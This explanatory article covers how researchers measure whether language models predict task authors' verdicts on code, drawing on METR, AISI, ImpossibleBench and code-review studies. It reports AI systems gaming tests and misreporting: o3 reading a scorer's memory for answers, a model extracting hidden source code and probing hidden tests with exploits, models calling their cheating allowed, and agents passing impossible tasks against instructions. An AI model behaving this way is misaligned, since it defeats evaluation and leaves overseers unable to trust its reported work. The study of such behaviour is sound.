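# Measuring how accurately language models predict which solutions task authors would accept

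## What is being predicted, and why a fluent account is not enough

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, and researchers measure how well they do it by giving them programming tasks and checking the results automatically. The task author usually supplies a specification, which describes in words what a solution must do, and a set of tests, which are small programs that run the solution on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected answer. Most authors also keep a reference solution, a working answer that they wrote or approved. In benchmarks, which are published collections of such tasks, the reference solution is often called the gold patch. The tests are commonly hidden, meaning that the solver, whether a person or a model, reads the specification and submits a solution without knowing which inputs the tests will try.

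Nobody has time to read every solution, so solutions that pass the tests count as correct. This usually works well enough, but a flawed test sometimes rejects a program that the task's author would accept, or passes one that she would reject. The right verdict then depends on what the author wanted. If she is not there to ask, a language model can predict her verdict and give an explanation that usually reads well, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers can measure its accuracy by collecting the author's verdicts on particular solutions, asking the model to predict them, and counting how often the two agree.

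### A median with two answers

Suppose the specification says "return the median of a list of numbers". The median is the middle value of the sorted list, but a list of even length has two middle values. The usual convention is to average them, but some programs take the lower one and some the upper one, and Python's standard library has a separate function for each choice. In the author's only test case, the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the expected answer is 3.

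Three solutions are submitted. Solution A averages the two middle values, returns 2.5 and fails. Solution B returns the upper middle value, 3, and passes. Solution C also passes, but it returns 3 only when the input is exactly the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and returns 0 for every other list.

The test alone is not enough to determine which of them the author would accept, because authors with different intentions could have written it. One author may have wanted the upper median and forgotten to say so. The upper median would then be an underspecified requirement, meaning something the author wants that the specification does not say. Another may have wanted the ordinary median and made a mistake, perhaps by rounding 2.5 up. A third may never have thought about even-length lists and filled in the test with the output of her own code, which happens to take the upper value.

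| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the test | fail | pass | pass |
| Author wanted the upper median and left it unsaid | reject | accept | reject |
| Author wanted the ordinary median and wrote the wrong answer | accept | reject | reject |
| Author has no preference | accept | accept | reject |

None of these authors agrees with the test on all three solutions, since every one of them would reject C.

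Solution C is a small case of reward hacking, satisfying a check without doing the task it is meant to verify. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program receives a score, the reward, and shifts towards whatever raised it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, applies the term to any cheating on a task, including cheating in evaluations, where the model receives no reward. In an example similar to Solution C, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast kernel (a routine for a graphics processor) and compared the output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for that answer and returned it.

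Hiding the tests makes such tricks harder but raises a question of fairness. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, argues that test instances may be hidden but task requirements should not be. If a specification demands support for valid JSON, a common data format, then an unseen JSON file is a fair hidden test. If the specification asks for JSON and CSV but the tests also demand YAML, the evaluator has added an unpublished requirement. By that standard, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is a fair input for the median task, but expecting the answer 3 is unfair because it adds a requirement that the specification doesn't state.

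The reference solution does not settle what the author requires either. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-formed task as one whose tests check part of what the specification requires. The reference solution does everything the specification requires, and also makes incidental choices that the specification leaves open. A solution that passes is certain to meet the specification only on the behaviour that the tests check. The median task is not well-formed in this sense, because the word "median" does not require 3. If the author's own code returns 3, that may be her requirement or one of her incidental choices.

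Solutions to real benchmark tasks can pass the official tests without meeting the written requirements. Yao and colleagues describe one that had to produce a compressed file smaller than a baseline. Whenever the file came out too large, the code cut it to one byte less than the baseline, which made it invalid as compressed data. It passed because the official test compared only the lengths. To look for more cases, they had an AI agent write new tests for the requirements in each specification, keep those that the reference solution passed, and run them on solutions that had already passed the official tests. Another agent discarded any test that went beyond the specification. Across five benchmarks, this audit refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%). The figure shows how often passing solutions failed the written requirements, as judged by AI agents and executable tests. It does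 not measure how often the task authors themselves would object.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone looking at Solution B might ask whether it will pass the tests, whether the task's author would accept it, or whether a model given the task would submit it. These questions sound similar, but their answers can differ.

Whether the tests will pass a solution depends on the code, and anyone who has the tests can run them and see. A model that predicts the result correctly without running anything has shown that it can trace code. Whether the author would accept the solution depends on the author's judgement, and the test results are only a clue to that. What the model will submit depends on its training, how the instructions are worded, and anything it may have worked out about the author.

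A model can therefore do well on one of these and badly on another. It can predict that the author would reject Solution C and then submit it anyway. METR found something close to this when o3 judged one of its own plans to be against the user's intention in ten out of ten tries. Conversely, a model that always writes the ordinary median never games a test, but it never satisfies an author who wants the upper median.

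Reported rates of reward hacking vary enormously between models. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, measured rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra covers 25 scenarios. These rates describe what models submit. Using them to measure how well a model understands task authors would violate construct validity, the requirement that a score measure the thing it is named after.

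### The prediction as a probability

The quantity of interest here is the author's verdict, and a model can state its prediction as

P(author accepts the solution | specification, tests, solution)

where the bar means "given". A plain yes or no will do as a predicted verdict too, but a probability carries more information, because the model can separate a solution it is sure about from one that is nearly a coin toss.

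To see how such a probability arises, suppose that 80% of authors who ask for "the median" want the ordinary one, 5% want the upper one and 15% have no preference. Suppose also that authors who want the ordinary median write 3 by mistake one time in forty, those who want the upper median always write 3, and those with no preference have code that produces 3 one time in five. Multiplying each share by the matching chance gives 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, which add up to 0.10. Dividing each product by that total gives the probabilities after seeing the test, which are 20% that the author wanted the ordinary median, 50% that she wanted the upper one and 30% that she had no preference.

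Authors who wanted the ordinary median or did not mind which median was used would accept Solution A, so its probability of acceptance is 0.5. Those who wanted the upper median or did not mind would accept Solution B, which gives it a probability of 0.8. Solution C suits none of these authors, so its probability is close to zero. If we instead assume that authors who want the ordinary median make a mistake one time in ten, not one in forty, Solution B drops to 0.5 and Solution A rises to about 0.69. Changing only the assumed error rate reverses the order of the two solutions.

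This calculation treats the test as evidence about the author, and the test's expected answer can be wrong. Treating a written objective this way goes back to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which takes the reward function a designer writes for a robot as evidence about what she wants and infers from it a probability distribution over the objectives she might have had. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching its target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never considers lava because her training terrain has none, so the robot has good reason to be uncertain whether crossing lava is acceptable.

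### Where explanations fall short

A model might give either of two plausible explanations of what the author of the median task wanted. One is that she prefers the upper median because it is always a member of the list. The other is that she wanted the standard median and the expected value is a rounding mistake. A reader who has only the task can't tell which is right, but the author's verdict on Solution A would settle it. Other explanations are too vague for any verdict to contradict. For example, the explanation that the author wants sensible results for even-length lists fits A and B equally well. Asking the model for the probability that the author would accept each solution produces a specific prediction that can be checked against her verdicts.

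A model's confident statement about what a task permits can also be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their behaviour in hacking exercises whose rules limited what they could attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models called their attempted cheating wrong less than half of the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, and AISI thinks that genuine misunderstanding may explain some of this. A model that misread the rules would give much the same answer as one that misreported what it knew. Because AISI asked about the models' own past actions, its result does not measure how well they would predict an author's verdict on somebody else's code.

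### What hangs on the verdicts

Judgements of this kind can greatly change a headline number such as METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half of the time. METR estimates it by running the model on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the successes and failures. It designs the tasks to be well specified, with success criteria that a program can check.

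In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, which is the kind of information a solver needs to write Solution C.

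METR's standard method counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as legitimate successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. All three calculations used the same model and the same runs, so the treatment of the disputed runs alone changed the estimate by a factor of about 24.

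METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals. The 270 hours should therefore not be taken as a serious estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

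METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide how to score the flagged runs. METR wrote in its 2025 post that on some tasks, telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack takes specialist knowledge and a careful reading of the code. In one set of runs, the model tried to read answers on the false assumption that they were in its files. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was unclear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is cheating.

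## Collecting the authors' verdicts

Testing a model's predictions requires verdicts to compare them with. In the median example, the author could give these verdicts by reading three short programs. But solutions to real tasks are usually patches, which are sets of changes to a large existing program, and the person who wrote the task may have left the project years ago. Researchers have therefore asked other people to judge in the author's place, or had authors write down their standards in advance. The meaning of a correct prediction depends on which method they used.

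### Whose verdict

Most of the evidence on programming comes from GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss changes to it. One person reports a problem in a post called an issue, and another proposes a fix, usually with tests, in a pull request. A maintainer, who helps run the project, then decides whether to merge the fix into the shared code. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 benchmark SWE-bench turned 2,294 such cases from twelve Python projects into tasks. The solver reads the issue and writes a patch, which must pass the tests that came with the merged fix.

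Under this arrangement, one person wrote the specification and often a different person wrote the tests, and they may have wanted different things. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from pull requests can also be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change rather than every patch that would solve the problem.

The most direct way to find out whether a task author would accept a solution is to ask them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for research tasks instead of programming tasks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models take on, and the other asked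 for a way to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors and web access. The original authors had worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got 2 and the other got 1, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

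These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not look up the answers, which weren't public. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own method. They were also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the reviews weren't blinded but think the papers were too poor for it to matter. They have published the reviews so that others can check.

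The agents also reviewed their own drafts, which comes close to predicting the authors' verdicts. A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the authors later found, but it gave them the same weight as minor complaints and mostly chose the milder grade of "weak reject". As Kirgis and colleagues note, its agreement with the authors proves little, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have agreed with them too. A collection of verdicts has to include solutions that the author accepts, so that researchers can distinguish good judgement from a tendency to reject everything.

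In-depth reviews take experts days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. A current maintainer is often easier to find than the original author and knows what the project expects of its code, but usually judges a task that somebody else wrote. Hired engineers are even easier to find, and several of them can judge the same item.

OpenAI used such a panel to check SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, for broken tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five experienced engineers, trained on the benchmark's goals and edge cases, reviewed each one. Of those 286 tasks, the engineers judged 249 to be broken, while AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 to be broken. The engineers said the main fault was tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. These verdicts were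 on tasks, not solutions, but they show how much the count can depend on who is judging.

A panel shows how competent readers understand a task, which may differ from what its author meant. Five engineers would probably all call the expected answer of 3 in the median task a mistake. If the author did want the upper median, all five would be wrong about her intention, and so would a model that agreed with them. Panels are suited to judging whether a task is fair, but they are a fallback for determining what its author intended. Researchers who use a panel for that purpose should report that they are measuring agreement with engineers.

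### Criteria first or verdicts afterwards

An author can also commit to her acceptance criteria before she sees any submissions. Vrdoljak and colleagues built 100 programming tasks this way. For each task, one engineer wrote a change request for a codebase she knows well, the reference solution, and the program that grades submissions. The specification and the tests therefore have a single author, unlike those in SWE-bench. Vrdoljak and colleagues instructed the engineers to build their graders around the question "would you merge it?".

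Each grader consists of criteria whose weights add up to 1. The author can mark some criteria as blockers, which cap the score if a solution fails them, and can add gates, which set the score to zero when triggered. For example, a patch that meets criteria worth 0.9 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.6 scores 0.6. If it also edits the project's own tests, and the author made that a gate, it scores 0. Blockers lowered the score of 7.8% of the 3,495 runs by seven models, and gates set another 2.3% to zero.

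The method takes little work once the grader exists, since nobody has to read 3,495 patches. The author also cannot relax her standards for a solution she likes. PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents replicate machine-learning papers, similarly relies on rubrics that the papers' authors helped write.

However, a grader is another set of tests and can be flawed in the same ways. Vrdoljak and colleagues require every grader to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For 35 of the 100 tasks, they also supplied a different valid solution that the grader had to pass. The other 65 tasks have no check that the grader accepts a correct solution other than the author's own. For 30 tasks, they supplied an adversarial solution that the grader had to fail. The authors also did not write the graders entirely before any model had attempted the tasks, because they ran a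 frontier model on each task five times while building it. Nobody has yet compared the scores with independent verdicts on the same patches, but Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to do this on a sample.

An author who judges solutions after seeing them can account for things she did not foresee. She may never have imagined a program like Solution C, but she would reject it on sight. The risk is that she had no view before she saw the solution and made one up on the spot, so there was no prior intention for the model to infer. A sensible compromise is to have her write down what would make her reject a solution, then show her the solutions and record her verdicts. The researcher can compare the two records to see which verdicts came from a standard she already held.

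The simplest verdict is accept or reject, and the model estimates the probability of acceptance. A finer scale also shows how close a solution came. The four weakest models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full marks on between 1.0% and 3.8% of runs, so a strict pass mark would hardly have separated them, but their partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. However, you can't tell from a score of 0.6 whether the author would accept the patch. A study that collects scores should also ask authors whether they would accept each solution, or else set the threshold for acceptance before anyone sees the results.

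### What the reviewer knows about the code

Reviewers judge the same code differently depending on what they are told about its author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four snippets of code. For each engineer and snippet, the researchers randomly chose whether the label described the author as junior or very senior, and whether it said the author had used AI.

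The engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it carried the senior label. The label raised ratings of the code by 0.15 and of the author's competence by 0.18, on scales where 1 is the standard deviation of a single question. The AI label had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect on perceived competence was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06).

Earlier studies had found a penalty for AI use. One, by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the effect came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used it. Butler and colleagues think this explains why their result differed, though they did not check whether every participant had noticed the AI label. They also did not ask whether the engineers would merge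 the code, and the senior label changed neither hiring recommendations nor the number of comments. A shift in ratings may therefore not change the verdict.

Removing names is not enough if reviewers' verdicts depend on information beyond the code itself. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience in 31 countries. Respondents did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason for rejection. They wanted to know whether the contributor had checked the change beyond the automated tests, would answer questions, and would maintain the code once it was merged. A model given only the specification, the tests and the solution lacks this information.

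In a study of predicted verdicts, the reviewer should also give her verdict before she learns whether the solution passed the tests. Otherwise the result may sway her, and a model that can only predict which solutions pass will seem better at predicting her independent judgement than it is. The model should also make its prediction before it is given the test results. OpenAI took a similar precaution by having its engineers form their own judgement before they read the automated analysis.

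### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study that asked maintainers to judge patches AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality. METR cold-emailed active maintainers and recruited four. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Together they cover 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 tasks. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

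The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, which METR drew at random from the benchmark's reference solutions. The tests came with the original pull requests, so the maintainers mostly did not write them. Their verdicts show what a current maintainer would accept, which may differ from what the test writers intended.

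METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would review any pull request, except that the project's automated checks were not available. METR told them instead that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write any. The review form asked for

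- a decision to accept the patch or request changes;
- the main reason for a rejection, which could be that the patch did not solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that the code was of poor quality;
- how far the patch had got towards something they could merge, from 0 to 100%;
- the time the review took, and the time they would need to write a proper patch themselves;
- their confidence in the decision, from 1 to 10;
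- comments in their own words.

The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not where any given patch came from. METR does not claim that they couldn't guess. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might remember a human patch already in the project. Each maintainer also reviewed several patches for the same issue, in separate waves. To check whether this repetition made the maintainers harsher or more lenient, METR estimated how the chance of acceptance changed from one wave to the next and found no effect (0.016 per wave, standard error 0.037).

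On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers had accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted for their strictness by dividing their acceptance rate for each model by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

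The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the project's standards or that person's were unusually high. METR also found that the test pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but it considers this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

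Many of the rejections concerned code quality, such as needless length or ignoring the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors, where the patch passed the tests without fixing the problem. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 4 Opus gained little over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in acceptance, but many more of its patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

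A rejection for poor style is weak evidence about whether the model understood what the patch was supposed to do. Recording the reason for each verdict lets researchers score predictions separately for patches that behave incorrectly and patches that work but are poorly written.

A larger problem for testing predicted verdicts is that METR's main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, not chosen at random, covering 27 issues. In one of those issues, the tests had rejected a valid patch. The data therefore include many patches that pass the tests but deserve rejection, like Solution C, and almost none like Solution A, which fails the test but which many authors would accept. A model that predicted rejection for every failing patch would score nearly perfectly on the failing patches.

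METR lists further limits. It studied part of one benchmark with one agent setup. The issues were old, and the human patches were short, averaging about 17 changed lines. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review comments, so METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. Better prompting might remove many of the reviewers' complaints. Standards in open-source projects may also shift as agents write more of the code. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has said that AI capabilities double every three to six months. The Decoder reports that this pace would quickly close even a two- to tenfold gap.

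### Repeat reviews and the noise ceiling

In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that their own projects had already merged. They still rated the 47 patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and put about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR concludes that the last step to acceptance is partly a matter of taste.

If reviewers are inconsistent, even a perfect model of their thinking will sometimes predict the wrong verdict. Let p be the chance that a reviewer accepts a particular patch. The best a predictor can do is to name the likelier verdict, which will be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach, is the average of this over all the items:

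noise ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose each of the human patches had p = 0.68. The best strategy would be to always predict "accept", which would be right 68% of the time. Two independent reviews of the same patch would both accept it or both reject it with probability 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.56, so a second review would match the first on about 27 of the 47 patches.

Suppose instead that the reviewers are perfectly consistent but disagree with the old decision on 32% of the patches, perhaps because the project's standards have risen. They would still accept 68% of the patches, but p would be 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Two reviews of the same patch would always agree, and a good enough predictor could be right every time.

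METR's 68% figure fits both cases equally well because each patch was reviewed only once. A second review of each patch could distinguish them. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's intervals for its adjusted scores don't include this uncertainty.

Two reviews per item narrow the ceiling to a range. Let d be the share of items on which the two reviews disagree. The ceiling is lowest if all the disagreement comes from items whose verdicts are coin tosses, while the rest are certain. Two reviews of a coin toss disagree half the time, so a share 2d of the items must be coin tosses. A predictor gets half of those wrong, so the ceiling is 1 − d. The ceiling is highest if every item is equally uncertain. Each item then has a probability q of getting the less likely verdict, where 2q(1 − q) = d, and the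 ceiling is 1 − q.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. With d = 0.25, the two formulas give an accuracy ceiling between 75% and 85%. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, which implies that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers it reviewed. A predictor that rejected every paper would therefore be right about 75% of the time, and even the best possible predictor could beat it by only about ten points. A reported accuracy of 80% could be close to the maximum.

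Having the author review the same solution again after a few weeks measures how consistent she is, whereas a second review by somebody else also reflects differences between people. If two maintainers never change their minds but disagree with each other on 30% of patches, a predictor that doesn't know which of them will do the review has a 50% chance of being right on those patches, so its ceiling is 85%. A predictor that knows the reviewer has a ceiling of 100%. When the aim is to infer a particular author's intention, her own repeat verdicts give the relevant ceiling, and a second person's verdicts show whether that person could stand in for her. Raw agreement is enough for this purpose, but scoring the predictions also requires statistics that correct for chance.

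### Merge decisions already on record

GitHub holds a huge number of maintainers' decisions that researchers can collect for free. A maintainer presumably accepted a pull request if she merged it and did not accept it if she closed it without merging, though the second assumption is weaker.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from 9,799 pull requests that AI agents had written and people had commented on. They read 717 of them, 353 rejected and 364 merged, with two annotators for each. Of the rejected pull requests, 126 (35.7%) had visible evidence that the agent's code had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for other reasons, such as going stale or duplicating a change someone had already submitted. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible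 reason for rejection.

If every silent rejection was a judgement on the code, at most 69% of these rejections were verdicts that a predictor should learn to match. If none was, the figure is 36%. Unexplained rejections are more common in other samples. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that 67.9% of sampled rejections came without clear feedback, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 59 of 92 had no explanation. Some pull requests are closed without any decision. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes some that closed automatically after a period without activity, and 23 that failed because of problems with the AI provider, such as a rate limit.

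Merges can also be misleading, because the reviewer may not have accepted the patch as the agent first submitted it. Peralta and colleagues found that in 7.7% of merged cases, a reviewer had added her own changes before accepting the code. In another 7.7%, the agent had revised its work after feedback. Pairing the first version of the patch with the final decision will train or test a model on the wrong label in those cases.

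The contributor's standing also affects whether a project accepts the work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 attempts by AI agents to make software run faster, in 582 projects. The acceptance rate was between 31% and 37% for agents with little record in a project and 70% for those with a good one. It also rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agents' work that the project had merged before. Merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed, but the content of the fixes did not otherwise separate accepted from rejected work. Standing matters for human contributors too. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests by Tsay and colleagues, in which a contributor's earlier dealings with the project raised the odds of acceptance more than the presence of tests did.

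A model trained or scored on such a record could do well by learning which projects welcome AI agents, without learning anything about what the maintainers wanted the code to do.

Qi and colleagues also ran some of the fixes. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement they claimed, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Among 23 rejected fixes whose claims they could check, 6 held up, though this was a small pilot that mostly used test workloads built by agents. Maintainers had evidently accepted some fixes that they would have rejected if they had measured them. A merge records what the maintainer decided with the information she had, which can differ from what she would decide after a careful review.

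Researchers can clean up the archive by keeping only rejections with a stated technical reason and merges that went through without changes. This removes much of the noise, but it takes effort (Peralta and colleagues needed two people for every case) and favours clear-cut examples over the borderline ones where predicting the author is hard. The remaining cases are also public, so a model may have seen the decisions in its training data. The archive is good for a quick first test and for finding candidate patches. To judge whether a model understands an author, researchers have to ask her for verdicts without showing her who wrote the code, and ask her again later about some of the same patches.

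## Building cases with deliberately flawed tests

Collecting verdicts from authors is slow, and authors do not always agree with themselves. An experimenter can avoid both problems by introducing the flaw herself. She starts with a task whose specification and tests agree, changes the tests, records the changes, and leaves the specification alone. She then knows which solutions should pass, regardless of the results of the changed tests. Because no reviewer assigns these labels, reviewer inconsistency does not lower the noise ceiling. She also knows how many flaws there are to find. UK AISI, by contrast, checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had picked by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

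METR's data on maintainers contain hardly any solutions that fail the tests but deserve acceptance. Changing a test lets an experimenter produce such cases on demand. However, the reference verdict then comes from a rule the experimenter chose, not from the real author, so its accuracy depends on whether the author would apply the same rule.

### Four changes to the median task

Suppose the intact specification asks for the median and says to average the two middle values when the list has even length. The intact test expects 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Solution A correctly passes, and Solutions B and C correctly fail because they return 3.

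The simplest change is to replace 2.5 with 3. A then fails while B and C pass. The correct verdicts are unchanged, so the test gives the wrong result for all three solutions.

The experimenter can instead make the tests contradict each other by keeping the check for 2.5 and adding one that requires 3 for the same list. A program that computes its answer only from the list cannot pass both, so any program that passes must do something else, such as treat the second call differently from the first.

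A third change weakens the check. For example, if the test only requires a result between the smallest and largest numbers in the list, a program that returns the first number will pass. In the extreme case, the check accepts an empty solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an accidental case involving GenProg, a program that evolves code by trial and selection. GenProg had to produce code that sorted a list, but the check tested only whether the output was in order, and its code passed by returning an empty list.

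The last kind of case keeps the test unchanged and adds a shortcut to the environment, such as a readable file containing the expected answers. A solution that copies 2.5 from the file produces the same output as Solution A, so the label has to depend on how each solution got its answer.

Altered and contradictory tests mostly produce cases where good solutions fail, while weak checks and planted shortcuts produce cases where bad solutions pass. A study needs both kinds of case, along with intact tasks. If every test had a wrong expected answer, a predictor could score perfectly by reversing each test result without reading the specification.

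### When 3 might not be a mistake

The change from 2.5 to 3 works because the specification above defines the result for even-length lists. The original specification didn't, so 3 could be either a reasonable convention or a mistake. A programmer who sorts the list and takes the item at half its length, counting from zero as most languages do, gets the upper middle value whether or not they meant to.

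The experimenter knows that she changed 2.5 to 3, but this cannot be inferred from the task. A model's prediction that the author would accept Solution B is therefore reasonable, even though it is scored as wrong.

She could instead change the expected answer to 7. No convention gives 7 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, so everyone will agree that the test is wrong, but spotting this takes almost no inference about the author. Cases between these two are more useful. For example, the specification might never mention even-length lists but include an example in which the median of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The task then contains evidence against a test that expects 3, but the model has to connect the example to the test.

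Planting flaws also makes them more common. In the earlier calculation, authors who wanted the ordinary median wrote 3 by mistake one time in forty, which gave Solution A a 0.5 chance of acceptance and Solution B a 0.8 chance. If an experimenter changes half of these authors' tests to 3, A's chance rises to about 0.90 and B's falls to about 0.16. A model that tends to treat tests as wrong will score well on such a collection and badly on ordinary tasks, where most tests are right. Researchers should therefore report results on altered and intact tasks separately, and should not tell the model how many tests they have altered.

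### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applied the method to 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two altered versions of each task.

The one-off version changes a single expected answer. In one contest problem, the task is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. The altered test requires 3, but the correct answer is 2. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, an error message was supposed to name a missing attribute, not the property that tried to access it. The added check requires the message to match the property's name as well.

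To confirm that the altered SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues ran the reference patch and an empty patch against each new test. Neither patch should pass an impossible test, so the researchers removed any alteration that either one passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions, and they acknowledge that some alterations written by a language model may be invalid.

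The check is useful, but it shows only that one correct solution fails, not that all of them do. The median test that expects 3 would pass this check, since the averaging solution and an empty one both fail the test. But Solution B passes the test and may be exactly what some authors want. The Astropy task may have a similar problem, because a message that mentioned both names could satisfy both checks. Running several independently written solutions against each altered test would catch many of these cases.

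The agents could read and edit the tests and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. They were instructed to leave the tests alone, and to stop if they found a test that contradicted the specification. Zhong and colleagues define a model's cheating rate as the share of impossible tasks it passes. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the rate was 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

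In a further experiment, an agent that found an error in the task could end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the original benchmark fell only slightly, so the models were not just giving up on every task.

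### What a cheating rate leaves out

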